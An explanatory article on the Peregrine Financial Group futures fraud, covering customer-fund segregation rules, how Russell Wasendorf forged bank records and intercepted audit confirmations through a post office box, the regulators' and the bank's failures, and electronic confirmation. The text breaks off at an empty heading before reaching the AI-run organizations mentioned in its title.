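# Reading customer balances directly from the bank: the Peregrine Financial fraud, the rules that followed, and AI-run organizations

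## Who holds futures customers' money and who reports the balance

Peregrine Financial Group was a US futures broker based in Cedar Falls, Iowa. Its founder and sole owner, Russell Wasendorf Sr., took more than $215 million of his customers' money over about two decades and hid the loss with forged bank records. The firm collapsed in July 2012. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of US futures markets, later sued Peregrine's bank. According to the CFTC's *Complaint Seeking Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2013), more than 24,000 customers lost most of the money they had placed with Peregrine.

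The bank knew the true balance all along, but the regulators and the outside accountant relied on a false one because their evidence came through Wasendorf. The same weakness can exist in any organization that supplies the evidence about itself, including one in which AI systems make most of the operating decisions and write the reports that people rely on.

### Margin and the futures broker

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a later date at a price fixed today. A farmer who will harvest corn in the autumn can sell corn futures in the spring to lock in the price. Gary Gensler, then the CFTC's chairman, similarly told senators that customers fix the price of corn, wheat or an interest rate so that they can get on with their business (*Examining the Futures Markets*, Senate Agriculture Committee, 2013).

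Either side of such a contract may end up owing money, so each puts down a deposit, called margin. Each day, the broker adds gains to the customer's account and subtracts losses. If the farmer has sold 5,000 bushels and the price rises by 20 cents a bushel, he owes $1,000 that day, which comes out of his margin. If the price falls, his gain is added to his balance. The amount a broker owes a customer therefore changes daily, depending on deposits, past gains and losses, and the current value of open positions.

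Customers trade on the exchange through a futures broker, formally a futures commission merchant (FCM), which takes their orders and holds their money. The broker sends part of their margin to the clearinghouse, which stands between buyers and sellers and guarantees the trades. A broker that does not belong to the clearinghouse sends that part through one that does. Peregrine was the second largest such broker outside the banks. The rest of the customers' money is held mostly in bank accounts and safe securities.

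### Segregation

Section 4d of the Commodity Exchange Act (*Dealing by unregistered futures commission merchants or introducing brokers prohibited*) requires the broker to treat margin, and any profit on it, as the customers' property. The broker must account for this money separately and may not mix it with its own or use one customer's money to back another's trades or debts. It may, however, pool customers' money in a single account, draw on that account to settle their trades and collect the commissions and charges they owe, and invest the money in government securities. The CFTC's *Investment of Customer Funds by Futures Commission Merchants and Derivatives Clearing Organizations* (2025) restates the purpose, which is to reserve the money for customers' own trading and make it easier to return if the broker fails.

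Since 1968 the statute has also applied to the depository, the bank or other institution that holds the segregated account. A depository may not hold, dispose of or use the money as though it belonged to the broker or anyone else other than the customers. For example, it may not treat the account as security for a loan to the broker's owner. The CFTC accused U.S. Bank of treating Peregrine's customer money as security for loans to Wasendorf, his wife and a construction company he co-owned.

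*Enhancing Protections Afforded Customers and Customer Funds Held by Futures Commission Merchants* (CFTC, 2013) describes the regulations in force before the reforms that followed Peregrine. A broker could deposit futures customers' money only with a bank or trust company, a clearinghouse or another futures broker. The account's name had to identify the money as belonging to customers, and the broker had to get an acknowledgment letter from the depository confirming that it knew whose money it held. The broker also had to keep enough in segregation to pay every futures customer's full balance "at all times".

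The law imposes these duties on the broker, but the broker can still break them, because it opens the account and its officers order the transfers. MF Global, another large futures broker, went bankrupt in October 2011 with customer money missing. Its trustee, James Giddens, told the Senate Agriculture Committee in August 2012 that the shortfall was still about $1.6 billion and that his investigation had concluded there was knowledge of the improper transfers.

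Pooling also means that neither the bank's balance nor the broker's ledger is enough to show whether all the customers' money is there. The bank holds one balance for thousands of customers and cannot tell how much they are owed. The broker's ledger lists what each customer should have, but it does not prove that the cash exists. A customer cannot check his own share with the bank. Someone has to compare the bank's total with the ledger's, and the rules gave that job to the broker.

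### Who supervised whom before 2012

The CFTC did little of the routine checking itself. Most of it was done by self-regulatory organizations, which the industry funds and the CFTC oversees. Gensler (2012), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Agriculture*, said that this arrangement was decades old and that Congress had affirmed it in 2000. The National Futures Association (NFA), the industry's own supervisory body, was Peregrine's front-line supervisor and had to audit the firm's customer accounts periodically. CME, the Chicago exchange group, was a front-line supervisor for other brokers.

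The CFTC in turn examined NFA. By 2012, CFTC staff were reviewing a small sample of NFA's working papers on brokers each quarter; before 2008, they had reviewed that part of NFA's work only infrequently. The examinations team had 46 people, 35 of them auditors, to oversee four self-regulators responsible for more than 4,341 registrants, including 115 futures brokers. CFTC staff occasionally examined a broker themselves, but only for a limited review of a particular matter. InvestmentNews reported in *Peregrine's fraud went undetected in two U.S. agency reviews* that Gensler attributed the reliance on self-regulators partly to the agency's $205 million budget, which he called inadequate.

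Each broker also had to hire an independent accountant to audit its annual financial statements. The accountant had to test the broker's controls over segregated money and report any material weakness to the self-regulator and the CFTC.

The bank's role was to hold the money properly and state the balance when someone entitled to the answer asked, not to supervise. Gensler told the senators that the CFTC had no online access to the accounts, so its staff could not look up balances themselves. NFA and the accountant wrote letters to the bank. Any balance the CFTC took from NFA's working papers was only as reliable as the letter in the file, so several layers of oversight could depend on a single letter.

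### A daily segregation report, worked through

The daily segregation report is the broker's own comparison of the two totals. An older version of the governing rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Segregated account; daily computation and record* (CFTC, 2001), required the broker to compute three figures as of the close of each business day: the customer money on deposit, the amount the law required to be there, and the broker's own remaining share. The broker had to finish by noon on the next business day and keep the computation for five years. No general rule required brokers to file these computations with NFA until July 2012. NFA's president told the Senate committee that Peregrine had already been filing false ones before then (Roth, 2012, *Testimony of Daniel J. Roth*).

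NinjaTrader's *Statement of Segregation Requirements and Funds in Segregation* (2022) shows that on October 11 of that year the broker needed $235.2 million for its customers and held $256.1 million at banks and other brokers, an excess of $20.9 million. An excess is normal because brokers put some of their own money into the segregated accounts, so that one customer's losses don't cause a shortfall in the money held for the others.

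The example below uses the same layout for an invented broker, with amounts in millions of dollars. The broker has taken customers' money out of its account at Bank B and reports a false balance for that account.

| | True position | As reported |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' cash balances | 96 | 96 |
| Net gains on open contracts | 3 | 3 |
| Customer accounts in deficit, added back | 1 | 1 |
| **Amount required** | **100** | **100** |
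| Cash at Bank A | 30 | 30 |
| Cash at Bank B | 25 | 45 |
| Cash and securities at another broker | 35 | 35 |
| **Amount held** | **90** | **110** |
| **Excess or (shortfall)** | **(10)** | **10** |

The third line adds back what customers owe the broker when they have lost more than they deposited. Those debts reduce the net total in the lines above, but the broker still owes its other customers in full.

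The excess is the amount held minus the amount required. If the broker actually holds *H*, owes *R*, and adds a false amount *f* to one bank balance, the report shows an excess of *H* + *f* − *R*. Here that is 90 + 20 − 100, or 10. The report shows an excess whenever the false amount is greater than the true shortfall, and the owner can hide each further dollar taken by adding another dollar to the same reported balance.

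Only Bank B's record conflicts with the report. The sums in the right-hand column are correct, so an examiner who adds them up again will find nothing wrong. Writing to Bank A and the other broker, or asking customers what they are owed, will not reveal a problem either, because those figures are true. The excess also looks normal, since a tenth of the amount required is close to the proportion that NinjaTrader showed.

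The CFTC publishes a table of each broker's required amount, assets in segregation and excess. The figures come from reports that the firms filed, according to the heading of the CFTC's *Selected FCM Financial Data as of December 31, 2024* (2025). Publishing them does not verify them, so a false excess would appear in the public table.

The broker could also cheat by understating what it owes customers. Suppose it reports its true bank balances, which total 90, but claims to owe customers only 80. The report again shows an excess of 10, and this time every bank will confirm its line. Customers can expose this version because they know their own balances. Asking the banks verifies only the bank balances, which are the half of the computation that Peregrine's fraud depended on.

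### How a paper confirmation travels

A bank confirmation is a bank's reply to an auditor or regulator who asks for a client's balance. Ordinarily, the auditor sends a form to the bank, and a bank officer signs it and returns it to the auditor. The CFTC (2013) described this process when it barred Peregrine's accountant from practicing before the agency.

Here, "the reporter" means the party whose account of the facts someone else is checking. The reporter may be a person, a firm or an AI system. At Peregrine it was the firm, and in practice Wasendorf. In the steps below, the reporter has a chance to interfere at every stage except the last.

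1. *The client consents.* Banks keep clients' affairs confidential, so the reporter normally has to authorize the reply, and can refuse. U.S. Bank's computer system carried a note that, at Wasendorf's request, the account had no authorization for balance confirmations, according to the CFTC.
2. *The auditor fills in the form* with the account's name and number and the date in question. The reporter may offer to prepare it, as Peregrine's accounting staff did for the accountant.
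3. *The auditor finds the bank's address.* Here the reporter may supply the address, either outright or inside some other document. Peregrine's staff told the accountant where to write. NFA used the address on what purported to be the bank's acknowledgment letter. It was a post office box, which Roth said was not at all uncommon for banks that hold customer money.
4. *The auditor posts the letter.* The reporter may carry it instead, or hand over an envelope that is ready for the mail. Peregrine's accountant did the mailing herself, in an envelope that the firm's staff had given her.
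5. *A bank employee looks up the balance, writes it down and signs.* A reporter who has got hold of the letter can do the writing and the signing.
6. *The bank returns the form to the auditor.* The reporter may return the answer in the bank's place, with a different number on it.
7. *The auditor compares the answer with the broker's report.* The reporter has nothing left to do.

The address is the most useful item on this list to a forger. If he controls it, he receives the auditor's letter even when she is careful to mail it herself, and he can mail back a forged answer that looks just as she expected and gives her no reason to question the client. Refusing consent helps him much less. If the request has reached the real bank, the auditor gets a refusal or no reply, and she can ask the client to explain.

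A direct channel is a route from the record-holder to the overseer on which the reporter handles neither the question nor the answer. A paper form can meet this definition if the auditor gets the bank's address from a source independent of the reporter, fills in and posts the form herself, and receives the reply straight from the bank. The reporter may still have to consent, but he can do so without handling the letter. A direct channel does not protect against a bank employee who is willing to lie.

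This is hard to police because a direct confirmation and a forged one can both leave a form with a balance and a signature on it. An examiner who opens the file a year later can check the balance against the broker's report. To learn whether the confirmation came directly from the bank, she would have to find out where the address came from and who handled the letter on the way, and the form doesn't record either.

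## How Peregrine's balances were forged and why the checks passed them, 1992 to 2011

Peregrine opened a checking account for its customers' money at Firstar Bank in Cedar Falls on August 3, 1992. The same day, a Firstar vice president signed an acknowledgment letter stating that the money belonged to Peregrine's customers and that the bank could not take it to cover Peregrine's debts. Firstar became U.S. Bank after a merger in 2001. Court papers call the account the 1845 account, after the last four digits of its later number.

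Most of the evidence about the account comes from the CFTC's suit against the bank. The bank denied many of the allegations in the CFTC's June 2013 complaint. In *United States Commodity Futures Trading Commission vs. U.S. Bank, N.A.* (2014), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Iowa set out the uncontested facts and identified the disputes a jury would have to decide. Wasendorf's own version comes from a signed statement he left in July 2012, when he sensed that the fraud was coming out and tried to kill himself.

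### One person opened the bank's mail

Wasendorf wrote that the key to the fraud was his sole access to the account. According to InvestmentNews' *Peregrine chief Wasendorf lied to regulators, U.S. charges*, the bank mailed its statements directly to him, and within a few hours he made counterfeits and gave them to Peregrine's accounting department. He wrote that nobody else ever saw a real statement. He used Photoshop, Excel, scanners, and laser and inkjet printers, and he claimed to have forged almost every kind of document the bank produced, including its letters. At first he forged statements from two banks, Firstar and Harris, but after he closed the Harris account he had only one set to falsify.

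The accounting department did not know the bank statements were forged and used them in its ordinary work. A company normally guards against false books by comparing its ledger with the bank's statement and explaining any difference. Peregrine's staff did this, but with a statement Wasendorf had forged. Roth (2012), NFA's president, told senators that the firm's reconciliations, general ledgers and trial balances were false to the extent that they relied on the forged bank records. Peregrine's daily segregation reports, monthly statements and annual certified accounts were also false. An examiner could trace a figure from the annual accounts through the ledger to the bank statement and find agreement at each step, because every record depended on the same forgery.

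Wasendorf also restricted what U.S. Bank could tell other people, instructing it to direct all communications about his accounts to him. In January 2008 he told it not to allow any balance confirmations on the 1845 account. In October 2009 he asked that any inquiry go to either Douglas Boe, a senior vice president, or Hope Timmerman, the assistant relationship manager in Cedar Falls. He told the bank more than once that he wanted to know if anyone asked about the account.

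Timmerman testified that he was more persistent about this than other clients, but she never asked him why. The CFTC alleged that the bank knew these demands were highly unusual. The bank replied that it would have directed communications about the account to him anyway. That is plausible for a firm run by its owner, and it helps explain why the instructions caused so little alarm.

### The size of the gap

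Between May 2005 and June 2012, the balance of the 1845 account ranged from about $177,000 to $54 million and averaged about $15.7 million, according to the CFTC. Peregrine eventually reported a balance above $200 million. The true balance shrank in the later years, from more than $33 million in the account and a subaccount in September 2008 to about $7.6 million in the account in August 2011.

Joy McCormack, a CFTC investigator, reconstructed the account's movements from June 2008 to July 2012 by entering every transaction on the bank's statements into a spreadsheet. The district court accepted her summary as evidence over the bank's objection. These were the deposits, in millions of dollars:

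| Source of deposits | Amount |
|---|---|
| About 700 customers, in 1,400 checks and one wire | 11.5 |
| Peregrine's segregated account at JPMorgan Chase, in twelve wires | 94.0 |
| Peregrine's other customer-related accounts at U.S. Bank | 6.9 |
| Sources unrelated to customers, including Wasendorf himself | 6.5 |
| **Total** | **119.0** |

Over the same four years, $162 million left the account. Of this, $108.5 million went to the segregated account at JPMorgan Chase and about $145,000 went directly to customers. Wasendorf took a net $35.7 million for purposes unrelated to customers. The CFTC's complaint lists more than $13.5 million for his research and publishing firm, $10.5 million for his construction company and $5 million for his restaurant. He also spent customers' money on an investment in Romania, his airplane and his divorce settlement.

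In September 2012 Wasendorf pleaded guilty to embezzling $215.5 million over twenty years. The $35.7 million is about a sixth of that. If all the stolen money passed through the 1845 account, he took roughly $180 million of it before June 2008. In January 2013 the court sentenced him to fifty years in prison.

Accounts differ on when the forgeries began. *Peregrine Financial Group* (Peterson, 2014) dates the systematic forgery to 2006, although it describes earlier falsified financial statements and embezzlement possibly going back to the 1990s. An earlier start is more convincing because Wasendorf wrote that he began by forging Firstar statements, and the bank stopped using that name after the 2001 merger. He also made his post office box look like a Firstar address at first and a U.S. Bank address later.

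The number of victims is also uncertain. The court in the criminal case put it at more than 13,000 customers, while the CFTC's complaint put it at more than 24,000. The bankruptcy trustee counted about 17,000 futures accounts, according to Peterson. Peregrine's records were so poor that the trustee did not know at first how many customers the firm had, and he received three times as many claims as he expected, some of them duplicates or disputed. The 13,000 figure has the firmest basis because it accompanies the guilty plea, but the three counts may not cover the same kinds of customer.

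### The post office box

Anyone who asked the bank could have discovered that Wasendorf's statements were forged, so he rented Post Office Box 706 in Cedar Falls and presented it as the bank's address.

The district court found that early in the fraud Wasendorf apparently sent NFA and the CFTC a forged bank statement that gave the post office box as Firstar's address. The regulators took the bank's address from a document that had come through Peregrine, either that statement or the purported acknowledgment letter that NFA's president described. When they wrote to the bank at that address, Wasendorf collected the letter, altered the documents they had asked for and sent back a reply.

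Intercepting the letters at the box also kept the bank from learning that anyone was requesting confirmations. A bank employee who received a request every year, for an account on which the client had forbidden confirmations, might have become suspicious of the client.

Wasendorf could use the box to intercept only mail addressed to it. If a request reached the branch by email or telephone, he had to rely on the bank's staff to obey his instruction not to confirm the balance. An auditor could also have reached the staff by looking up the branch's street address in a directory and writing there.

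### The outside accountant

Jeannie Veraja-Snelling, Peregrine's outside accountant, practiced alone in Glendale Heights, Illinois. She audited Peregrine's certified financial statements for 2011, which overstated the firm's position by more than $215 million. She sent her bank confirmation request to the address Peregrine's staff had given her, which was Wasendorf's post office box, and he forged a bank employee's signature on the reply.

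The confirmation was one of several failures the CFTC cited in its August 2013 order against her. The CFTC also found that she lacked the technical expertise to audit a futures broker, did not plan or staff the audits adequately, and did not identify that Wasendorf had exclusive control over the segregated account and the reporting of its balance. The order permanently bars her from practicing before the CFTC and requires her to give up her fee for the 2011 audit. She settled the charges, so these findings did not come from a trial.

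Her failure to notice that Wasendorf controlled the account probably did as much harm as her use of the wrong address. A post office box is unremarkable on its own, but it becomes suspicious when the auditor knows that only the firm's owner receives the bank's statements. By testing the firm's controls, she could have learned which bank balances most needed an independent check.

NFA did little to compensate for the weaknesses of Peregrine's auditor. NFA's auditors had little contact with her and did not review her working papers, and some did not learn until 2012 that hers was a one-person firm. Anyone who compared her file with NFA's would have found two confirmations that agreed with Peregrine's report and looked independent, although Wasendorf had answered both requests himself.

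### Earlier warnings

Both regulators had found problems with Peregrine's handling of customer money before they had any reason to suspect its bank statements. According to Fox's (2012) slides for the electronic confirmation company Confirmation.com, NFA charged Peregrine in December 1996 with, among other things, miscalculating its segregated funds and failing to keep enough money in segregation.

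In 1999 the CFTC itself audited Peregrine. Its 35-page report found an inaccurate segregation record and intentional misstatements in a financial filing, according to the district court. When the auditors asked about questionable accounts, Peregrine's staff changed their answers several times. The auditors concluded that the firm seemed to be looking for the answer that best suited its capital requirements. They recommended a warning letter and a referral to the CFTC's enforcement division.

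The CFTC did not audit Peregrine again until 2007, when it conducted only a limited review. InvestmentNews found examinations for 2008 and 2011 on a list obtained through a public records request, but a CFTC official said the 2011 examination did not take place because the agency lacked the resources. That examination would have covered compliance with foreign exchange rules, so it might not have included the 1845 account.

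The 1999 findings did not expose the forged balance, but they gave the CFTC evidence that Peregrine would mislead an auditor. The CFTC therefore had good reason to verify the firm's bank balances through a channel the firm could not tamper with. The court wrote, more mildly, that the audit should have led the CFTC to watch Wasendorf more closely.

### The two replies of May 2011

NFA received the true balance in May 2011. A compliance officer at Peregrine, who knew nothing of the fraud, asked Timmerman to confirm the 1845 account's balance for NFA's audit. On May 13 Timmerman emailed NFA the completed form, which showed a balance of $7,181,336.36, while Peregrine had been reporting more than $200 million.

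An honest employee's request had bypassed both of Wasendorf's protections. The form reached the banker without going through the post office box, and she answered it despite his January 2008 instruction. Her reply went to NFA without Wasendorf handling it.

Wasendorf soon found out. The CFTC's complaint alleges that Timmerman told him, but the district court leaves open whether she or the compliance officer did. He told Timmerman there had been a mistake in the confirmation and asked for a copy of the form she had received, which she gave him. On the next business day he sent NFA a "corrected" version with Timmerman's forged signature and a balance of $218,650,550.96. NFA accepted it without question or further investigation.

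The forged balance was about thirty times the true one, a difference of more than $211 million. The two numbers have almost no digits in common, so a clerical slip such as a missing zero could not explain the difference. To believe the second form, someone at NFA had to accept that a banker had looked up the account, written down the wrong number and then corrected it.

The independent review that NFA later commissioned examined how its staff had handled the two replies. *PFGBest Update*, a February 2013 blog post by the brokerage firm RCM Alternatives, summarizes the review as finding that the field supervisor did not compare the balance on the bank's confirmation with Peregrine's documents. It also reports that the staff auditor who put the paperwork together accepted the corrected copy and did not raise the discrepancy with anyone more senior, assuming that the supervisor would deal with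 it.

A telephone call to Timmerman could have settled it, because she had sent the first form herself and knew what balance she had written. Asking for another form would have helped only if NFA had sent the request directly to her, because a request mailed to the bank's address on file would have gone back to Wasendorf.

The bank also had a clue, because the form Timmerman completed listed Post Office Box 706 as the address of U.S. Bank's Cedar Falls branch, where she worked. The bank later argued that she would not necessarily have uncovered the fraud even if she had known the address was false. That may be right, since a wrong address can be a typing error. But NFA had written the address on its own form, and a banker who asked about it could have learned that NFA had been using it for the bank's mail.

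An inquiry that month would have come too late to save most of the money, because the account was already about $211 million short of what Peregrine claimed. But the inquiry could have prevented Peregrine from taking another fourteen months of deposits.

### What the review of NFA's audits found

NFA announced a review of its audit practices on July 16, 2012, a week after it took emergency action against Peregrine, according to Guilfoile, Pazzol and Brockway's *NFA Announces Review of FCM Audit Practices*. NFA first said it would retain the law firm Jenner & Block, as Law360's *NFA Hires Jenner & Block For Post-Peregrine Audit* reported. Berkeley Research Group (BRG), a consulting firm hired by NFA, produced the report that NFA published at the end of January 2013.

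BRG's investigators reviewed more than 190,000 NFA documents, totaling over three million pages and including more than 166,000 emails and attachments. They interviewed 32 people: 25 current or former NFA employees, the court-appointed receiver, the founder of Confirmation.com, and five former Peregrine officials, including Wasendorf.

Many of BRG's criticisms concerned the auditors NFA sent. According to RCM Alternatives, 18 of the 23 staff members who audited Peregrine between 1995 and 2012 had come straight from college. Their supervisors often had less than two years' experience. Auditors testified that the working environment did not encourage junior staff to ask questions. Peregrine's compliance director intimidated some auditors, but they did not report this to the appropriate supervisors. One person BRG interviewed called the audits "essentially a paper exercise."

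*NFA Ignores Independent Audit Criticism and Pats Themselves On The Back* (Finberg, 2013) quotes further findings from BRG, which wrote that some NFA auditors did not always show enough professional skepticism when they assessed the risk of fraud. BRG also found that they paid too little attention to Peregrine's internal controls, and that some did not know Wasendorf was the only person in the firm with access to the original bank statements. Without knowing this, an auditor could easily mistake the statements in the accounting department for documents straight from the bank.

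NFA's auditors could also have detected the fraud from Peregrine's finances, without any reply from the bank. Between 2000 and 2011, the firm lost more than $12 million and Wasendorf put more than $69 million of capital into it. An owner can lawfully support a losing business if he has the money, but BRG found that the auditors did not fully examine where Wasendorf's money came from. If they had asked for evidence of his income, he would have had to explain a large sum that no bank statement for the 1845 account could justify.

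BRG made 21 recommendations. The National Futures Association (2013) announced on January 31 that its board had accepted them and would appoint a special committee to oversee carrying them out. The recommendations covered auditors' hiring, training, supervision and continuing education. BRG also wanted NFA to test firms' internal controls more thoroughly, look into the qualifications of their outside auditors and examine the source of any capital that owners paid in. It also called for more certified fraud examiners and daily supervision of brokers' and customers' money.

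NFA's leaders emphasized the more favorable findings. BRG had concluded that NFA's audits were competent overall and followed the procedures the industry's Joint Audit Committee required. Unlike in Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, no customer had complained and no whistleblower had come forward. BRG described the forgeries as numerous and convincing. Todd Petzel, who chaired an NFA special committee, conceded that NFA "could have been more inquisitive" in some areas.

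RCM Alternatives and Finberg both objected that NFA's announcement passed over the worst findings. Karen Wuertz, a senior vice president at NFA, disagreed in *NFA Responds to Forex Magnates About BRG Report* (Finberg, 2013). She pointed out that NFA had publicly committed to all 21 recommendations, and she matched each criticism with a passage in the press release. For example, she responded to the finding that auditors did not know who saw the original statements by citing the recommendation to test internal controls more.

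Her answer only partly addresses the charge. Readers of the release would have learned what NFA planned to improve, but not that its auditors had not known that only Wasendorf had access to the statements. The critics were also dissatisfied with the consequences for NFA's leadership. Four top executives gave up their bonuses for the year, and senior management stayed in place.

NFA's defense is strongest for the years in which it received only forged replies. An auditor who gets a convincing confirmation and finds that it agrees with the firm's report has followed the standard procedure, even if that procedure is weak. The defense does not hold for May 2011, when NFA had a genuine reply from the bank that contradicted Peregrine's report. A routine comparison of the two balances would have exposed the problem. BRG also found that NFA managers, supervisors and directors had previously spotted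 forged documents at other firms, so they knew forgery was possible.

NFA's chairman, Chris Hehmeyer, also argued in July 2012 that NFA's auditors deserved credit for uncovering the fraud through electronic confirmation. RCM Alternatives disputed this by citing an NFA director's account in the BRG report. By that account, the move away from paper began after 2008, when Bank of America told NFA that it would no longer accept paper confirmations.

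### What U.S. Bank knew

The CFTC sued U.S. Bank in June 2013 on two counts. It alleged that the bank had used customers' money as security for loans and had held the money improperly by treating the segregated account as an ordinary checking account from which Wasendorf could pay himself.

The bank approved the loans in September 2008, with $6.4 million for Wasendorf's construction company and $3 million for Wasendorf and his then wife. The money was for an office building in Cedar Falls with Peregrine as the main tenant. Peregrine guaranteed the $3 million loan from the start and the construction loan from August 2011. Each guaranty gave the bank a security interest in any property the bank held in which Peregrine had "an ownership interest." Each also gave the bank a right of setoff, which would let it take what it was owed from Peregrine's accounts.

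U.S. Bank argued that the guaranties did not cover customers' money because it was not Peregrine's property. The CFTC cited testimony from a manager involved in approving the loans, who said that in July 2012 he had assumed the bank could take money from the 1845 account if it needed to. The district court left the meaning of the guaranties to a jury. It noted that the employees' ignorance could count against the bank, because if they believed 1845 was an ordinary commercial account, they may well have meant the guaranties to include it.

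The court interpreted "use" of customers' money broadly. Under that reading, if the guaranties covered the account, the bank had used the money as soon as it acquired the right to take it, even though it never took it. After Peregrine's bankruptcy, the bank claimed security only over $896,350.56 in the firm's own account and promptly turned over the balance of the 1845 account to the trustee. The court ruled for the bank on a narrower point, finding that it had not improperly used the money merely by considering the balance when deciding whether to lend.

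The second count depended on what the bank's employees knew about the payments. U.S. Bank had a serious argument, because a bank that sees only one of a broker's segregated accounts cannot tell from the balance whether a withdrawal takes customers' money or the broker's excess. A broker may keep some of its own money in a segregated account and may move customers' money between segregated accounts at different banks, so it can lawfully empty one account if the others hold enough.

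The CFTC's best evidence was where the payments went. On December 5, 2008, $370,000 moved from the 1845 account to Wasendorf's construction company, whose account had held $7,109.83 a few days earlier. A check for $371,823.96 cleared the company's account the same day. In February 2010, Wasendorf moved $3,005,150 from the 1845 account to the construction company, which held $425.13 at the time. The next day, a check from the company's account to U.S. Bank paid off his personal loan.

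Under the fiduciary law that the court applied to such transfers, the bank would be liable if it actually knew that Wasendorf was breaching his duty to customers, or if it acted in bad faith by deliberately avoiding knowledge for fear of what an inquiry would reveal. Negligence was not enough. The court called actual knowledge a close question and left both that and bad faith to a jury. It singled out the period after May 13, 2011, because by then Timmerman had seen a form that called the account a customer segregated account and gave a false address for her branch, and Wasendorf had already told the bank not to confirm the balance.

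The evidence about what the bank's employees understood is mixed. The CFTC alleged that Timmerman had written in at least six loan documents that the law required Peregrine to segregate its customers' balances. But Boe testified that he had no idea what a segregated account was, and Timmerman testified that she did not know the purpose of the 1845 account. The court listed as uncontested that no employee responsible for the loans understood the 1845 account to be a segregated account or had reviewed the bank's own acknowledgment letters. However, the bank's computer systems connected the account with the words "CEA Customer Segregated Accounts" (CEA is the Commodity Exchange Act). U.S. Bank had at least eight other futures brokers as clients, but it had no policies or training for segregated accounts until after July 2012.

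The loan file also gave the bank false figures from Peregrine that it could easily have checked against its own records. For the 2008 loans, Peregrine submitted a financial statement from August 2004 that listed $90,135,225 in the 1845 account. The CFTC argued that this should have alerted the bank, because the account had never held more than $54 million. The court found that the record supported the $54 million ceiling only from June 2008 onward. The bank said that the figure was one of 48 line items and that none of its employees had reviewed it. Nobody had the job of comparing it with the bank's own record for that date.

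In its defense, U.S. Bank argued that customers lost money because the CFTC had let Peregrine continue operating after the 1999 audit. The court rejected this argument, holding that a regulator's failure to detect a fraud should not stop it from enforcing the law against others, since the public would then lose the law's protection because of the agency's mistake.

The two sides also disagreed over how much the bank might owe. The CFTC sought $35,665,995.40, the net amount that Wasendorf had taken from June 2008 onward. The bank replied that it had received only fees and $323,784.24 in loan interest, and had lost $6.7 million on the construction loan. The court allowed the CFTC to seek compensation for any customer losses the bank had caused. The two sides later settled, so no jury decided whether U.S. Bank had broken the law.

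Customers would have had large losses even if the case against the bank had fully succeeded. By July 2014, those who had traded on US exchanges had recovered 37 percent of an estimated $372 million, according to Peterson. He calculated that they would still be missing 45 percent if the bank paid $44.5 million, the sum of the loans and transfers the CFTC had challenged.

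## Electronic confirmation and the collapse of July 2012

NFA replaced its mailed confirmation forms with Confirmation.com, a private network that carries auditors' questions to banks and returns the banks' answers. The accountant Brian Fox founded the company, which launched the service in 2000. According to Fortune's *Preventing a Peregrine repeat for less than a dollar a day* (2012), hundreds of banks used it by August 2012, and 25 of them, including Bank of America, accepted confirmation requests only through it. An auditor paid between $23 and $115 to confirm all of a client's accounts at one bank for one date.

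Fox (2012), in *Confirmation.com's Role Uncovering the PFGBest Fraud*, writes that NFA switched to Confirmation.com in the aftermath of MF Global's collapse in October 2011. NFA told all its futures brokers about the change and said it would require the service in every future audit.

### How a request travels through the system

According to Accounting Today's *The End of a 20-Year-Old Fraud*, the auditor first logs in to the network, which confirms her identity and accepts a request in a standard format, addressed to another member. Checking the auditor's identity mainly protects the bank, which would breach its client's confidentiality if it gave a balance to an impostor. The check would not have hindered Wasendorf, who impersonated the bank rather than an auditor.

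Electronic confirmation would have hindered Wasendorf most by changing how the auditor chooses the respondent. The auditor picks the bank from a list that the confirmation company has already validated, rather than copying an address from a document in the client's file, so his post office box would have been useless. CPA Practice Advisor (2010) described this feature two years before Peregrine failed. With paper requests, auditors had to mail the forms themselves to make sure they went to valid addresses, according to BNN's *The Benefits of Utilizing Electronic Confirmations for Clients and Auditors*, but this weaker safeguard had not protected Peregrine's accountant.

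Next, the client authorizes the request. This step defeats none of the forgeries, but it meant Wasendorf could no longer appear to cooperate while answering the request himself. He had to either let it reach the real bank or visibly delay it.

The network then authenticates the bank's respondent and delivers the request. Fox's slides describe three levels of checks: whether the confirmation service is secure, whether the organization answering is legitimate, and whether the individual clerk is authorized to answer. A forged signature does not satisfy the third check, and Wasendorf had no credentials as a U.S. Bank respondent.

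Finally, the reply returns to the auditor through the network, so the client cannot alter it on the way. Wasendorf could still have sent NFA a correction by email or post, as he did in May 2011, but it would have worked only if the examiner had trusted it over the bank's own reply in the system.

An electronic format gives no protection by itself. According to Roth, Wasendorf forged print-outs of the bank's daily online balance summaries. A forger can also copy a bank's website or send email under a banker's name. Barbara Porco, a Fordham University accounting professor who had worked on a research project with Confirmation.com, told Fortune that a fraudster might still manage a false verification through the company's system but would find it "more challenging."

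The system also makes auditors rely on the company that runs the network, rather than on the client's documents, to identify banks correctly. A false entry in the company's directory could mislead every auditor who used it. Fortune columnist Eleanor Bloxham pointed out that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees US audit firms, said it had no jurisdiction over confirmation services. Fox replied that his customers and business partners reviewed his company's processes. Bloxham thought this was inadequate because some audit firms were using the service in place of their own checks. She wanted regulators to certify confirmation companies.

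### The power to delay or refuse

Because the client must authorize electronic confirmation, he has some control over when it happens. Wasendorf kept NFA's form for about a week before returning it, and Peregrine still held customers' money during that time. A dishonest client could use such a week to move assets, destroy records or prepare an explanation.

Wasendorf could not make the past balance true by paying money in later, because an audit confirmation normally covers what an account held on a past date. A client who knows the date in advance, however, can borrow enough to fill the account for that day. Confirmation.com let auditors schedule a request for a future date, which saves time but would give that opportunity to a client who learned of the request.

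A client can stop the confirmation by refusing it, but refusing draws attention. In another case, a fund manager named James Shepherd delayed and then refused when an accountant asked to verify the fund's cash through the service. The company's press release, *Confirmation.com Uncovers Another Multi-Million Dollar Financial Fraud*, credits the accountant's insistence with leading to the discovery of his fraud. The bank's answer played no part in that account because Shepherd never allowed the request.

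In Accounting Today's *Audit Confirmations Helped Unmask Peregrine Fraud*, Fox said that resistance to his service was a red flag and that he had seen the pattern several times. This is plausible, but he did not say how many honest clients had also hesitated, perhaps over the fee or the privacy of their accounts, so resistance is a good reason to look harder at a client but weak evidence of fraud.

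The overseer's power to respond to a refusal therefore matters a great deal. NFA could freeze a broker that would not show where its customers' money was, while a private accountant can do little more than report the problem or resign. Regulators soon wanted to remove the broker's choice to refuse. At a CFTC meeting on July 26, 2012, an agency official outlined direct electronic access to brokers' accounts that would require a broker's permission only once, according to the securities trade group SIFMA's *CFTC Technology Advisory Committee Meeting*.

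### From the June examination to the bankruptcy

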